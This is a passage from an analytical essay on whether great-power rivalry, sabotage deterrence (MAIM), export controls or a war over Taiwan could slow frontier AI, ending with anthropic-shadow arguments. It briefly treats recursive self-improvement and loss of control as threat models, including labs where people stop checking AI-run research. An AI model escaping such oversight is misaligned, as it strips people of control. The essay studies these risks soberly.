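The two kinds of AI could become harder to separate. Pruet and colleagues think general systems are gradually taking over specialised tasks. If armies came to need frontier models to plan operations or direct large numbers of drones, governments would have a direct reason to pay for those models from military budgets. Ukraine has not reached that point, and drones that depended on distant data centres would again be vulnerable to jamming.

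### A national AI project

The best-known argument that rivalry would lead to a state-run AI project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AI to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Automated researchers would then make years of progress in a much shorter time and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argued that a country that got there even slightly ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive military advantage. He did not believe the US government would leave such a technology to start-ups with weak security, and predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028.

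He also wanted the United States to win this race. China would receive a share of the civilian benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its politics. Karlin doubts that China could believe such a promise. If China rejected the deal, it would have strong reason to keep racing.

U.S. officials have adopted the language of a national AI project, but the government has not taken charge of training frontier models. In October 2026 companies were still doing that work in both the United States and China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump hosted the launch of the Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025, but private companies were to pay for it. In November 2025 he ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to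 scientific research. Karlin wrote in May 2025 that the Trump administration seemed committed to Aschenbrenner's plan. That judgement now looks premature, although Aschenbrenner's own deadline has not passed.

Private investment in AI has grown so much that a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would now make less difference. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 per cent of American output, or about $122 billion a year at today's output. The Apollo programme reached 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. Epoch AI calculated that three years of spending at the Apollo rate could pay for a training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's, about two years earlier than otherwise expected. But AI investment is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI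 compute*. An Apollo-sized project would add only about a quarter to that, and some of the money would raise the price of scarce chips rather than buy more of them.

A government could do more by pooling the compute that already exists, much of which is outside the top laboratories. If the leading developer has a fifth of a country's AI compute and the state gives it the rest, its compute rises fivefold at once. If compute had been tripling every year, that equals about eighteen months of growth. The state can do this only once, and afterwards growth again depends on new chips.

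Rivalry could also speed AI up by weakening safety work. Karlin expects companies and countries to neglect safety if it takes resources away from the race. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a similar warning from Anthropic in May 2026, and the statistic that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. That statistic doesn't show that the race was responsible, and Anthropic was then arguing for tighter limits on China's access to chips. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that such limits can provoke a faster effort, since they may push China to build its own advanced chip industry sooner.

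### Whether a wartime economy could afford it

Karlin doubts that a country at war with an equal could spare resources for AI. He points to the 1940s, when America's economy was three times the size of Germany's, and thinks that without this margin America probably would not have tried to build the atomic bomb.

The argument from economic size is weaker than it looks. If the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak, a country with a third of the output could have matched it for 1.2 per cent. That is a lot for one weapon, but feasible in a major war. Field estimates that munitions took roughly 40 per cent of American manufacturing in 1944. The B-29 programme cost over $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the atomic bomb. Germany, on the weaker side of Karlin's comparison, still spent heavily on the V-2 rocket. A government facing an evenly matched opponent may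 even be keener to gamble on a new weapon, because it can't count on winning with ordinary ones.

The cost of AI itself would give Karlin a stronger argument. An investment of $1 trillion a year is roughly 3 per cent of American output, and about eight times the Manhattan Project's peak cost in today's terms. Private investors are paying most of it because they expect a profit. If a war ruined that expectation, the government would have to spend far more than Roosevelt did on the bomb just to keep AI growing at its old pace. If it spent less and relied on the existing data centres, most progress would have to come from better algorithms.

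Karlin also expects a broken supply chain, which is a serious problem. The United States faced a version of it in 1942. By April, Japan had cut off almost all of the United States' supply of natural rubber. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, the loss further reduced American productivity and hurt the country's military capability. The government responded by paying for the mass production of synthetic rubber. Rockoff explains that it chose a material that German chemists had developed in the late 1920s and licensed to an American oil company, and that worked well enough for car and truck tyres.

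So a wartime government can replace a vital import if somebody already knows how to make a substitute, as Samsung and Intel largely do for chips. But rubber was the only strategic material for which the United States had effectively no domestic source, while a new chip factory depends on several foreign suppliers. The rubber programme is a reasonable precedent only if those suppliers can still ship their goods during the war.

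## The case that rivals would hold each other back without a war

A government that fears a rival's AI can speed up its own development, obstruct the rival's, or do both. If both sides obstructed each other effectively, AI development might stall without a war or an agreed pause. They could do this by threatening sabotage or by restricting access to hardware, as the United States has done since October 2022 by tightly limiting sales of advanced chips to China.

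This kind of standoff falls somewhere between a setback and a deliberate pause. A state that holds back because a rival would otherwise wreck its data centres has chosen to slow down, but it doesn't want the slowdown for its own sake.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The sabotage version, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

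In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states have reason to fear a rival's advanced AI project whether it succeeds or fails, and that promises of good behaviour won't reassure them. If the rival gained sole access to superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could match them, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of its AI instead, other states would be in danger too.

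Rivals also have reason to act early. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", which is recursive self-improvement carried to the point where AI does all the research on its successors. A country a few months ahead at that point might become impossible to catch before anyone could respond.

Finally, frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings. Many laboratories have lax security, and the chips come through a fragile supply chain. A country that tried to protect all of this would fall behind while it did so.

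A worried state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and would physically strike data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a stalemate because each side can see that the other would wreck a bid for dominance, which makes the bid a poor investment. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*, which regards deterrence as promising, points out that this reverses the usual logic of a race, because trying to slow the rival ends up slowing both.

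The stalemate would be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would last some years, in which states could move to a more stable arrangement with verification. It would also be partial, since the threats concern bids for superintelligence and especially automated research. Companies could go on improving AI by slower methods, so even if MAIM worked perfectly, it might slow AI development rather than stop it.

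*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar world. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. In the paper's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, AI develops slowly because countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects and sometimes do. MIRI prefers an internationally agreed halt. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He wanted force to back up an agreement, whereas MAIM is supposed to work before there is one.

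### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that an AGI race lacks what made that situation stable. In its nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that has probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Victory is worth V, retaliation after a failed strike costs D, and the attempt itself costs I. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

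πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Suppose a state loses 10 units of value by attacking and another 1,000 if the attack fails and its rival retaliates. The prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify an attack with an even chance of success, and 100,000 to justify one with a 1 in 100 chance. If the rival's arsenal is secure, almost any prize is therefore too small to justify an attack, and a state that waits survives.

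Waiting is dangerous in the paper's AGI race. If the leader's AI works as intended, the leader completely dominates everyone else and the loser has no second strike. If it doesn't, the loser is ruined along with the leader.

This is a good reason to distrust the nuclear analogy, but MAIM doesn't depend on it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme relies on disrupting a project beforehand and doesn't require retaliation afterwards. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the United States was still at war with it in 2026.

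A different objection is that the threat may be too weak to deter. According to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well try. As an invented example, suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage only destroys the project, racing brings an expected gain unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. If the saboteur could also impose a further loss of 90, racing would bring an expected loss once that chance passed about 47 per cent.

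Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research. AI development could also slow even if the threat deters nobody, because a rival that wrecks a project delays it. But the rival would have to be able to wreck it, probably more than once.

### Knowing when to act

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it, and several critics say MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless. They propose the intelligence recursion as a red line instead, and say that some ambiguity does no harm. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the generals have never said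 exactly how destructive an attack would have to be.

But AI takes over research gradually and inside a company's own computers, so rivals would find it harder to notice than a national blackout. A laboratory where AI does most of the research and people approve the results might look the same from abroad as one where people have stopped checking. Rivals might also have no time to respond, as David Abecassis of MIRI warned, because a recursion might run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree to draw the line earlier, with more margin.

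That monitoring is probably the weakest part of the scheme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal admits. MIRI thinks its sabotage scenario stays stable only while states can see a lot of one another's work. It also notes that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt them. It is hard to see how anyone would deliberately keep security at that level.

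Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and Khoja want them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states might refuse, in a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors checking either would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that states won't rush into verification, but think the prospect of sabotage would give them a reason to accept it.

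*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also contains disagreement about which part of the race is most dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks it is the long period before AGI, when governments are guessing at one another's capabilities and may guess wrong, so a faster and more open race could be safer. If she is right, MAIM has a drawback, because a successful standoff would keep both countries in that period for years. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. On his view, a standoff that slowed everyone down would be more valuable, provided that nobody struck first.

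### Hidden data centres

Sabotage also requires a target, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. MIRI agrees that interference is currently feasible, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

Better algorithms could make AI projects harder for rivals to detect. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, a result that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, and 3,000 chips are much easier to hide. The largest projects might still need enormous sites, but a rival watching only those would miss a smaller project that had reached a capability threshold the largest passed years earlier.

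Defences could also improve. *Against racing to AGI* considers what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The only threat left would be a missile strike, and the paper calls that situation dangerously unstable. MAIM depends on having milder steps to take first, and better security would remove those steps.

RAND's advice conflicts with this scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals would read as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and it opposes restricting the pace of progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by their RAND colleague Michael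 Mazarr, also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance. A government that took RAND's advice on resilience might well make war less likely, but it would also remove the vulnerability that was supposed to hold AI back.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, and that other governments would have the foresight to respond aggressively if it tried. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI, and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Their reply is convincing about spying and cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence that an American or Chinese leader would order a strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

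James Fearon's contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues makes such a strike look even less likely. He argues that AGI won't give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal, or a perfect defence against one. The task is too complex, nobody can rehearse it realistically, and the defender can respond with decoys or other means of delivery. If leaders believed this, they would have less to fear from a rival's superintelligence, and so less reason to sabotage it, because their own weapons would still protect them from invasion. They would also have a strong reason not to bomb the rival's data centres, which would make a threat to do so less credible.

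Leaders may not believe it, though. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, right or wrong. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to become useless might attack anyway.

An attack could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues worry that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack. MIRI rates the risk of war as high both in its sabotage scenario and in a race led by the American government, but low if countries agree on a halt. The dispute has continued, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) directs readers to MAIM, its critics and RAND research on the dangers of preventive attack.

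Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least adds warnings and intermediate steps. That is a reasonable defence of adopting MAIM, but it gives less support to a forecast of a peaceful standoff. If the race creates strong pressure for war and MAIM only moderates it, then in some of the scenarios where rivals hold AI back, they will also end up fighting.

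### Export controls

Export controls obstruct a rival without destroying anything. American controls leave Chinese companies with less compute than they want, and China's own chips don't yet make up the difference. The clearest sign that this shortage has slowed a leading developer is the delay to DeepSeek's model in 2025.

The effect on the best Chinese models looks smaller. Wildeford and Delaney thought in April 2025 that the two countries were probably only months apart, and the Council on Foreign Relations gave much the same estimate in September 2026. These are rough judgements, but if the controls were crippling Chinese AI, the gap should have grown visibly in those seventeen months. Without the controls, though, China might have caught up.

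A country can be severely short of chips and still be only months behind its rival. Suppose again that effective compute grows sixfold every year. A country with a ninth of its rival's compute and equally good algorithms would then be about fifteen months behind. If effective compute doubled each year instead, the same shortage would put it more than three years behind. The controls would therefore cause a longer delay when progress is slow than in the present boom.

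The United States has also not imposed a complete chip embargo. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors under licence. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Chinese regulators adopt the proposed ban on having advanced chips made abroad, China may also reduce its own supply for a while, though the purpose would be to build an industry that foreign controls can't affect.

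None of this stops the American companies that lead in AI, because they can still buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, and they set the pace at which the world's best AI advances. To slow them, China would have to obstruct their supplies in return. It has some means to do this, because it refines most of the world's rare earths and has already restricted exports of them to put pressure on the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. An embargo that achieved this in peacetime would slow the most advanced AI, but it would also cost China export income and invite retaliation.

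Unlike export controls, sabotage can reach the leader, whose project rivals have most reason to fear. Export controls could also make sabotage more likely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China good reason to keep competing. If export controls destroyed it, China would have more reason to sabotage American projects, and perhaps to consider war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

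### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither mentions a limit on what anyone may build. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for all AI, so the term doesn't mean that the countries are negotiating over superintelligence in Hendrycks's sense.

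Bessent described the aims in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The incident channel would let each country promptly warn the other when something went seriously wrong. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

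The channel could matter most in the situation that MAIM's critics fear. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the breach as an attack. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to share.

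Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss their red lines regularly, and the dialogue gives them a forum. But a standoff would need threats that both sides believed and some way to check on each other's laboratories, and the announced terms provide neither. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump says he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, which would leave export controls, the only restraint already in use, outside the talks.

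## The anthropic case that a setback is likelier than it looks

Studies of navies, chip factories and deterrence can show how likely a war is and how much AI development it would stop. The anthropic argument adds a different kind of evidence, the fact that we exist to ask the question. The argument grew out of a more modest idea about volcanoes and asteroids, and most of the difficulty lies in extending it to a forecast of war over Taiwan.

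### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Scientists often estimate the risk of a natural disaster by counting traces of earlier ones. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this count will be too low for any disaster that tends to kill the people who would have done the counting.

Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the probability that the disaster happened during some period of the past, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. For someone alive afterwards, the probability of having such a disaster in their past is

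P(disaster, given that we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Including the 500 planets without an eruption, 550 would still have people to study the rocks, and only 50 of these, or about 9 per cent, would have traces of an eruption. Scientists who took 9 per cent as the risk would be underestimating the true figure of 50 per cent by a factor of 5.5.

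The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody ever survives it, no observer will find its traces, so a clean record is no evidence of safety. But with a 99 per cent chance of survival instead of 10, the scientists would underestimate the risk by only about half a per cent. A conventional war over Taiwan would leave plenty of people to record it, so this effect gives almost no reason to think historians have undercounted such wars.

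Ćirković and colleagues apply their correction to hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from records on Earth, such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. Astronomers can reduce the bias with evidence from elsewhere, by looking for asteroids directly or counting exploding stars in other galaxies. They add that the distant past is generally a poor guide to man-made dangers anyway.

Correcting the record of past catastrophes can make the future look more dangerous, but only because the uncorrected record understates the risk. Ćirković (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that a huge catastrophe may well happen in the future, but we can't expect to find traces of one in our recent past, because we wouldn't be here to find them.

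### The pin and the balloon

Past luck may also have left us in a more delicate position than we realise. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core with a 50% chance of exploding and sterilising the planet in every 100 million years. The Earth has existed for about 45 such periods, so its chance of lasting this long would be about 1 in 35 trillion. People living on an Earth that had survived would see nothing wrong, and might expect billions more quiet years when they should expect something more like 100 million.

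That is still plenty of time, and Turchin is more worried that a planet in this position could be close to a threshold, where a small human action with no precedent in nature would be enough to set off the disaster. In the bomber example, a plane that has landed with holes in it is safe, but one still flying home may break up if the pilot turns sharply.

Turchin's main example is runaway global warming, since the climate's tipping point may be closer than the Earth's history suggests. He excludes asteroids because people can't accidentally make a large impact more likely. He includes nuclear war, which could matter for AI. The long peace between nuclear powers may have depended more on luck than it seems, and a struggle over chips could end it. But we could be greatly underestimating that luck only if a nuclear war would have left few observers, and Karlin thinks nuclear war was never likely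 to kill everyone.

### From the past to the future

Both arguments use the fact that observers exist now. A war next year can't change that fact, so we can't predict from it alone whether the war will happen. To do that, we also have to consider the observers who would live after the war and treat our position among them as evidence.

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) explored where this kind of reasoning leads. In one thought experiment, Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Adam should reason as if he were picked at random from everyone who will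 ever live. If no deer comes, he will be one of the first two people among billions, which is extremely improbable. If a deer does come, there may never be more than two people, and his position is unremarkable. Adam should therefore expect the deer to come.

The UN++ experiment has the same structure, but people could conceivably carry it out. In 2100 an all-powerful world government learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts (violent explosions in space) may soon damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90 per cent chance of happening. The government resolves that after any burst it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of people who ever live by some factor m. Suppose there is one possible burst and m is 1,000. The ordinary odds of the burst are 9 to 1, but if it happens, people living in 2100 are in a position a thousand times less typical. The odds therefore become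 9 to 1,000, and the government should now give the burst a probability of less than 1 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't think the resolution would give the government any power over gamma rays. It would be like a falling barometer, which indicates rain without causing it. He also thinks Adam could be rational to expect the deer and still be wrong, because SSA misleads people who live at the very beginning. Likewise, thinking about future observers could at most give us a reason to be more confident that a war over Taiwan is coming, but those observers can't push China's leaders into one.

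UN++ is a precedent for forecasting a physical event from one's place among observers. But like the Doomsday argument, it favours the outcome with fewer people, while Karlin needs an argument that favours the outcome with more.

### The collider that kept failing

In September 2008 the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, broke down soon after it was first switched on. Some people had feared that its collisions would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. After the breakdown, people joked that the machine had to fail, since otherwise nobody would be left to notice, and Banerjee's *The post LHC universe?* repeated a comment about the shutdown from the physicist Peter Woit's blog.

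The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions on the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that if one of those collisions had been fatal, nobody would be here to report it. They prefer a calculation by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, which uses the age of the Earth. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough for observers to appear before a disaster. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters happen less than once in a billion years. This kind of anthropic reasoning is useful because it replaces the biased record with independent data about planets.

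Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many times the Large Hadron Collider would have to break down before people should consider an anthropic explanation. He compared the breakdowns to a coin that keeps landing heads. Two heads in a row are very weak evidence that the coin is biased, but someone who still believes it is fair after 100 should have changed their mind earlier.

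In *But if it comes up heads 100 times*, a copy of the discussion, one reader starts with odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly. Anyone still alive is certain to have seen a deadly collider fail, while a safe one is delicate enough that it might fail one time in five. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of a deadly collider by five, and after 13 failures the two explanations are about equally likely. Another reader, who allowed for sabotage, thought it would take about 30. Several others rejected the approach because a magnet is no more likely to burn out in a deadly collider than in a safe one.

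One reader asked whether nobody having yet built a superhuman AI meant that building one would wipe out humanity. This was essentially the AI version of the argument, 14 years before Kruel's. Another doubted that survivors of a deadly collider would owe their lives to a string of freak accidents, and thought they would more probably live in a world where people had no inclination to build colliders. This is a good point about AI too, because if selection favours histories in which people survive, it favours a deliberate pause as well as a war, and it most favours whichever kind of escape was most probable to begin with.

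People sometimes confuse the anthropic joke with a theory by the physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth* describes their theory that an influence from the future would keep the collider from producing many Higgs particles. They proposed testing this by having a computer draw a card from a deck of 100 million hearts and one spade, and shutting down the collider if the spade came up. Their theory requires a physical influence that travels back in time, while the anthropic argument requires only that dead people make no observations. The collider has since run for years, so its early failures can't have been the only thing preventing human extinction.

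### Kruel's chip shortages

Kruel's post of October 2022, which Miller and Turchin quote in full, puts AI in the place of the collider. Anything that keeps computing power expensive counts as a breakdown, such as cryptocurrency miners buying up chips, a pandemic or a war over Taiwan. Kruel also thought this selection effect would hide the true danger, because survivors would see a world in which AI had not yet killed anyone.

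The first two of Kruel's three examples had already happened when he wrote, so his argument was partly an explanation of recent history. But those events are weak evidence, because they hardly slowed AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after he wrote, and by 2024, as Miller and Turchin noted, Nvidia looked likely to make three million of its H100 AI chips in a year. A shortage would save observers only if it stopped the dangerous AI. Of the three examples, only the war over Taiwan seems capable of that, and it hasn't happened.

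### A digit of π and seven coins

Miller and Turchin try to show why someone might expect such a war before there is clear evidence of it. Suppose you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know, and go to sleep. While you sleep, someone tosses seven coins whose results depend on quantum events. You will wake up only if your guess was right (a 1 in 10 chance) or all seven coins land heads (a 1 in 128 chance).

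If 1,280 people were in this position, each with their own digit to guess, about 128 would guess correctly. Of the remaining 1,152, about nine would wake up because their coins all landed heads. So about 137 people would wake up, and 128 of them, or 93 per cent, would have guessed correctly. Someone who wakes up should therefore be fairly confident that their guess was right.

Quantum immortality, the claim that you will always find yourself in a branch of reality where you survived, turns this into a paradox. If you are certain tonight that you will wake tomorrow, it seems you should already be 93 per cent sure of your guess, even though you can't learn a digit of π by going to bed in a dangerous room.

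The digit is the same in every branch, but the coins land differently in different branches. There is a 90 per cent chance that you guessed wrong, in which case you guessed wrong in every branch and wake only in those where the coins land seven heads. On this way of counting, someone who believes in quantum immortality should expect the coins to save them.

In the AI version, the digit stands for whether advanced AI is deadly by nature, and the coins stand for lucky events that could keep it from being built. If AI is deadly, luck can't make it harmless, but in some branches a war might stop anyone from building it. The comparison works only if chance could still decide whether the war happens. That is plausible over several years, since small accidents can affect who leads a country or how a naval incident ends. If China's leaders had already firmly decided whether to fight, nearly all branches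 would go the same way.

Miller and Turchin see three ways out of the paradox. You can give up on estimating probabilities in such cases, or ignore quantum immortality. You can accept the strange result and believe you know the digit. Or you can accept a future anthropic shadow, in which chance events that will save you are more likely than they appear, and you may already be able to see signs of them. A growing risk of war over Taiwan would be such a sign.

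They think the third answer is worth taking seriously because the first two are so unsatisfactory. Someone who gave up on probabilities would struggle to plan a long-term investment, for example, because it pays out only if humanity survives and its value depends on why humanity survived. If AI turned out to be harmless because it was never very capable, shares in AI companies might do badly. If AI was powerful and people escaped by luck, the shares might do very well. It is no better to believe that you know a digit of π when you have no information about it. But this is an argument by elimination, and anyone who never believed in quantum immortality loses little by ignoring the paradox.

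Miller and Turchin also admit they haven't proved that a future anthropic shadow exists. In their thought experiment, nobody tosses the coins until you are asleep, so nothing you can see beforehand shows how they will land. The argument about Taiwan also needs future survival to change what we should expect to see today. They suggest this could happen if you are a random pick from whole life histories instead of from single moments. A history with more observers in its future would then be more likely to be yours from the beginning.

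### Karlin's premises

Karlin doesn't rely on quantum immortality. His argument uses the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), which counts observer-moments, and it has four premises:

1. If nothing interrupts development, people will build advanced AI soon, by roughly the early 2030s.
2. Advanced AI is lethal by default, so a history in which it arrives on schedule soon has no observers left.
3. Histories that survive contain most observer-moments, including moments like ours, because their later inhabitants remember or simulate the past.
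4. We should reason as if our present moment were a random draw from all observer-moments.

If all four claims are true, we are probably in a history in which humanity survives, and something will probably set AI back before it can kill everyone.

The third premise is crucial because Karlin needs surviving histories to contain more moments that feel just like ours. A long future full of people wouldn't be enough, because we already know that we are living in the 2020s. Suppose there are ten equally real histories that have been identical until now. In two of them a war stops AI, and in the other eight AI kills everyone. Our present happens once in each history, but later generations in the two surviving histories each run nine simulations of it. The surviving histories then contain 20 versions of our present, and the doomed ones contain eight. If ours is equally likely to be any of these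 28, there is a 71 per cent chance that it belongs to a history with a war. Without the simulations, the chance would be 20 per cent, the same as the share of histories in which a war happens.

Karlin acknowledges that nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences. He also points out that his argument doesn't imply that any particular person would survive, because later generations might simulate people who died in the war as well as those who lived.

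Karlin's second route to survival is a pandemic. Terrorists or a careless laboratory might use AI to design a pathogen that kills far more people than Covid did. He thinks this could produce a worldwide taboo against AI strong enough to overcome the commercial and military rivalry that now drives its development. He doubts it would matter much whether AI had really been responsible, since people would blame it anyway.

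We can't use the anthropic argument to work out which of these to expect. If one of the two surviving histories had a war and the other had a pandemic, each would end up with a probability of about 36 per cent. A deliberate pause would become more probable in the same way. To single out war, Karlin has to rely on ordinary evidence that it is more likely than the other ways of stopping AI.

The setback also has to last long enough for surviving histories to accumulate many observers. Turchin thought five years would be far too short. In a comment under Karlin's essay, he described a kind of war that might last long enough, in which drones attack every large data centre and chip factory. Small workshops, which are harder to destroy, could still make drones, so the attacks might continue indefinitely and leave civilisation stuck at that level of technology.

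Delay may not be the safest course. Karlin compares AI development to crossing dangerous ground, where it is best to go slowly if the danger is a minefield but to run if it is an artillery barrage. If waiting is the greater danger, perhaps because civilisation is in decline, then in most surviving histories people will have built AI quickly and been lucky. The anthropic argument would then give no reason to expect a war.

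Karlin looks for signs of the shadow in recent history, such as the return of large wars and the location of the world's most important chip factories in a disputed territory. He recounts how Mark Shepherd of the American company Texas Instruments visited Taiwan in 1968. Shepherd was furious that his steak came with soy sauce, and the economy minister told him that imperialists used intellectual property to bully poorer countries. The company still opened a plant there the next year. Karlin suggests that this unlikely beginning was perhaps "programmed under the Anthropic Shadow". This is the least convincing part of his case. The history of almost any industry looks improbable in hindsight, and Karlin himself gives an ordinary explanation, that the minister wanted to boost the economy and give the United States a reason to defend the island.

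### Why likelier also means sooner

A war can save people from advanced AI only if it happens first, so if AI would kill everyone in 2032, a war in 2040 would not help. The argument therefore adds probability only to wars before the date when AI would kill everyone. The sooner that date is, the fewer years the added probability is spread over, and the more each year receives.

Suppose the ordinary chance of a war that stops AI is 2 per cent a year, and deadly AI is five years away. The chance of such a war before then is just under 10 per cent. If surviving histories again contain ten times as many moments like ours, that chance rises to about 52 per cent, an average of about 10 per cent a year instead of 2. If deadly AI is 20 years away, the same weighting raises the chance of a war before it arrives from 33 per cent to 83 per cent, but the average is only about 4 per cent a year. People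 who expect advanced AI soon should therefore be the most worried about an early war, if they accept the rest of the argument.

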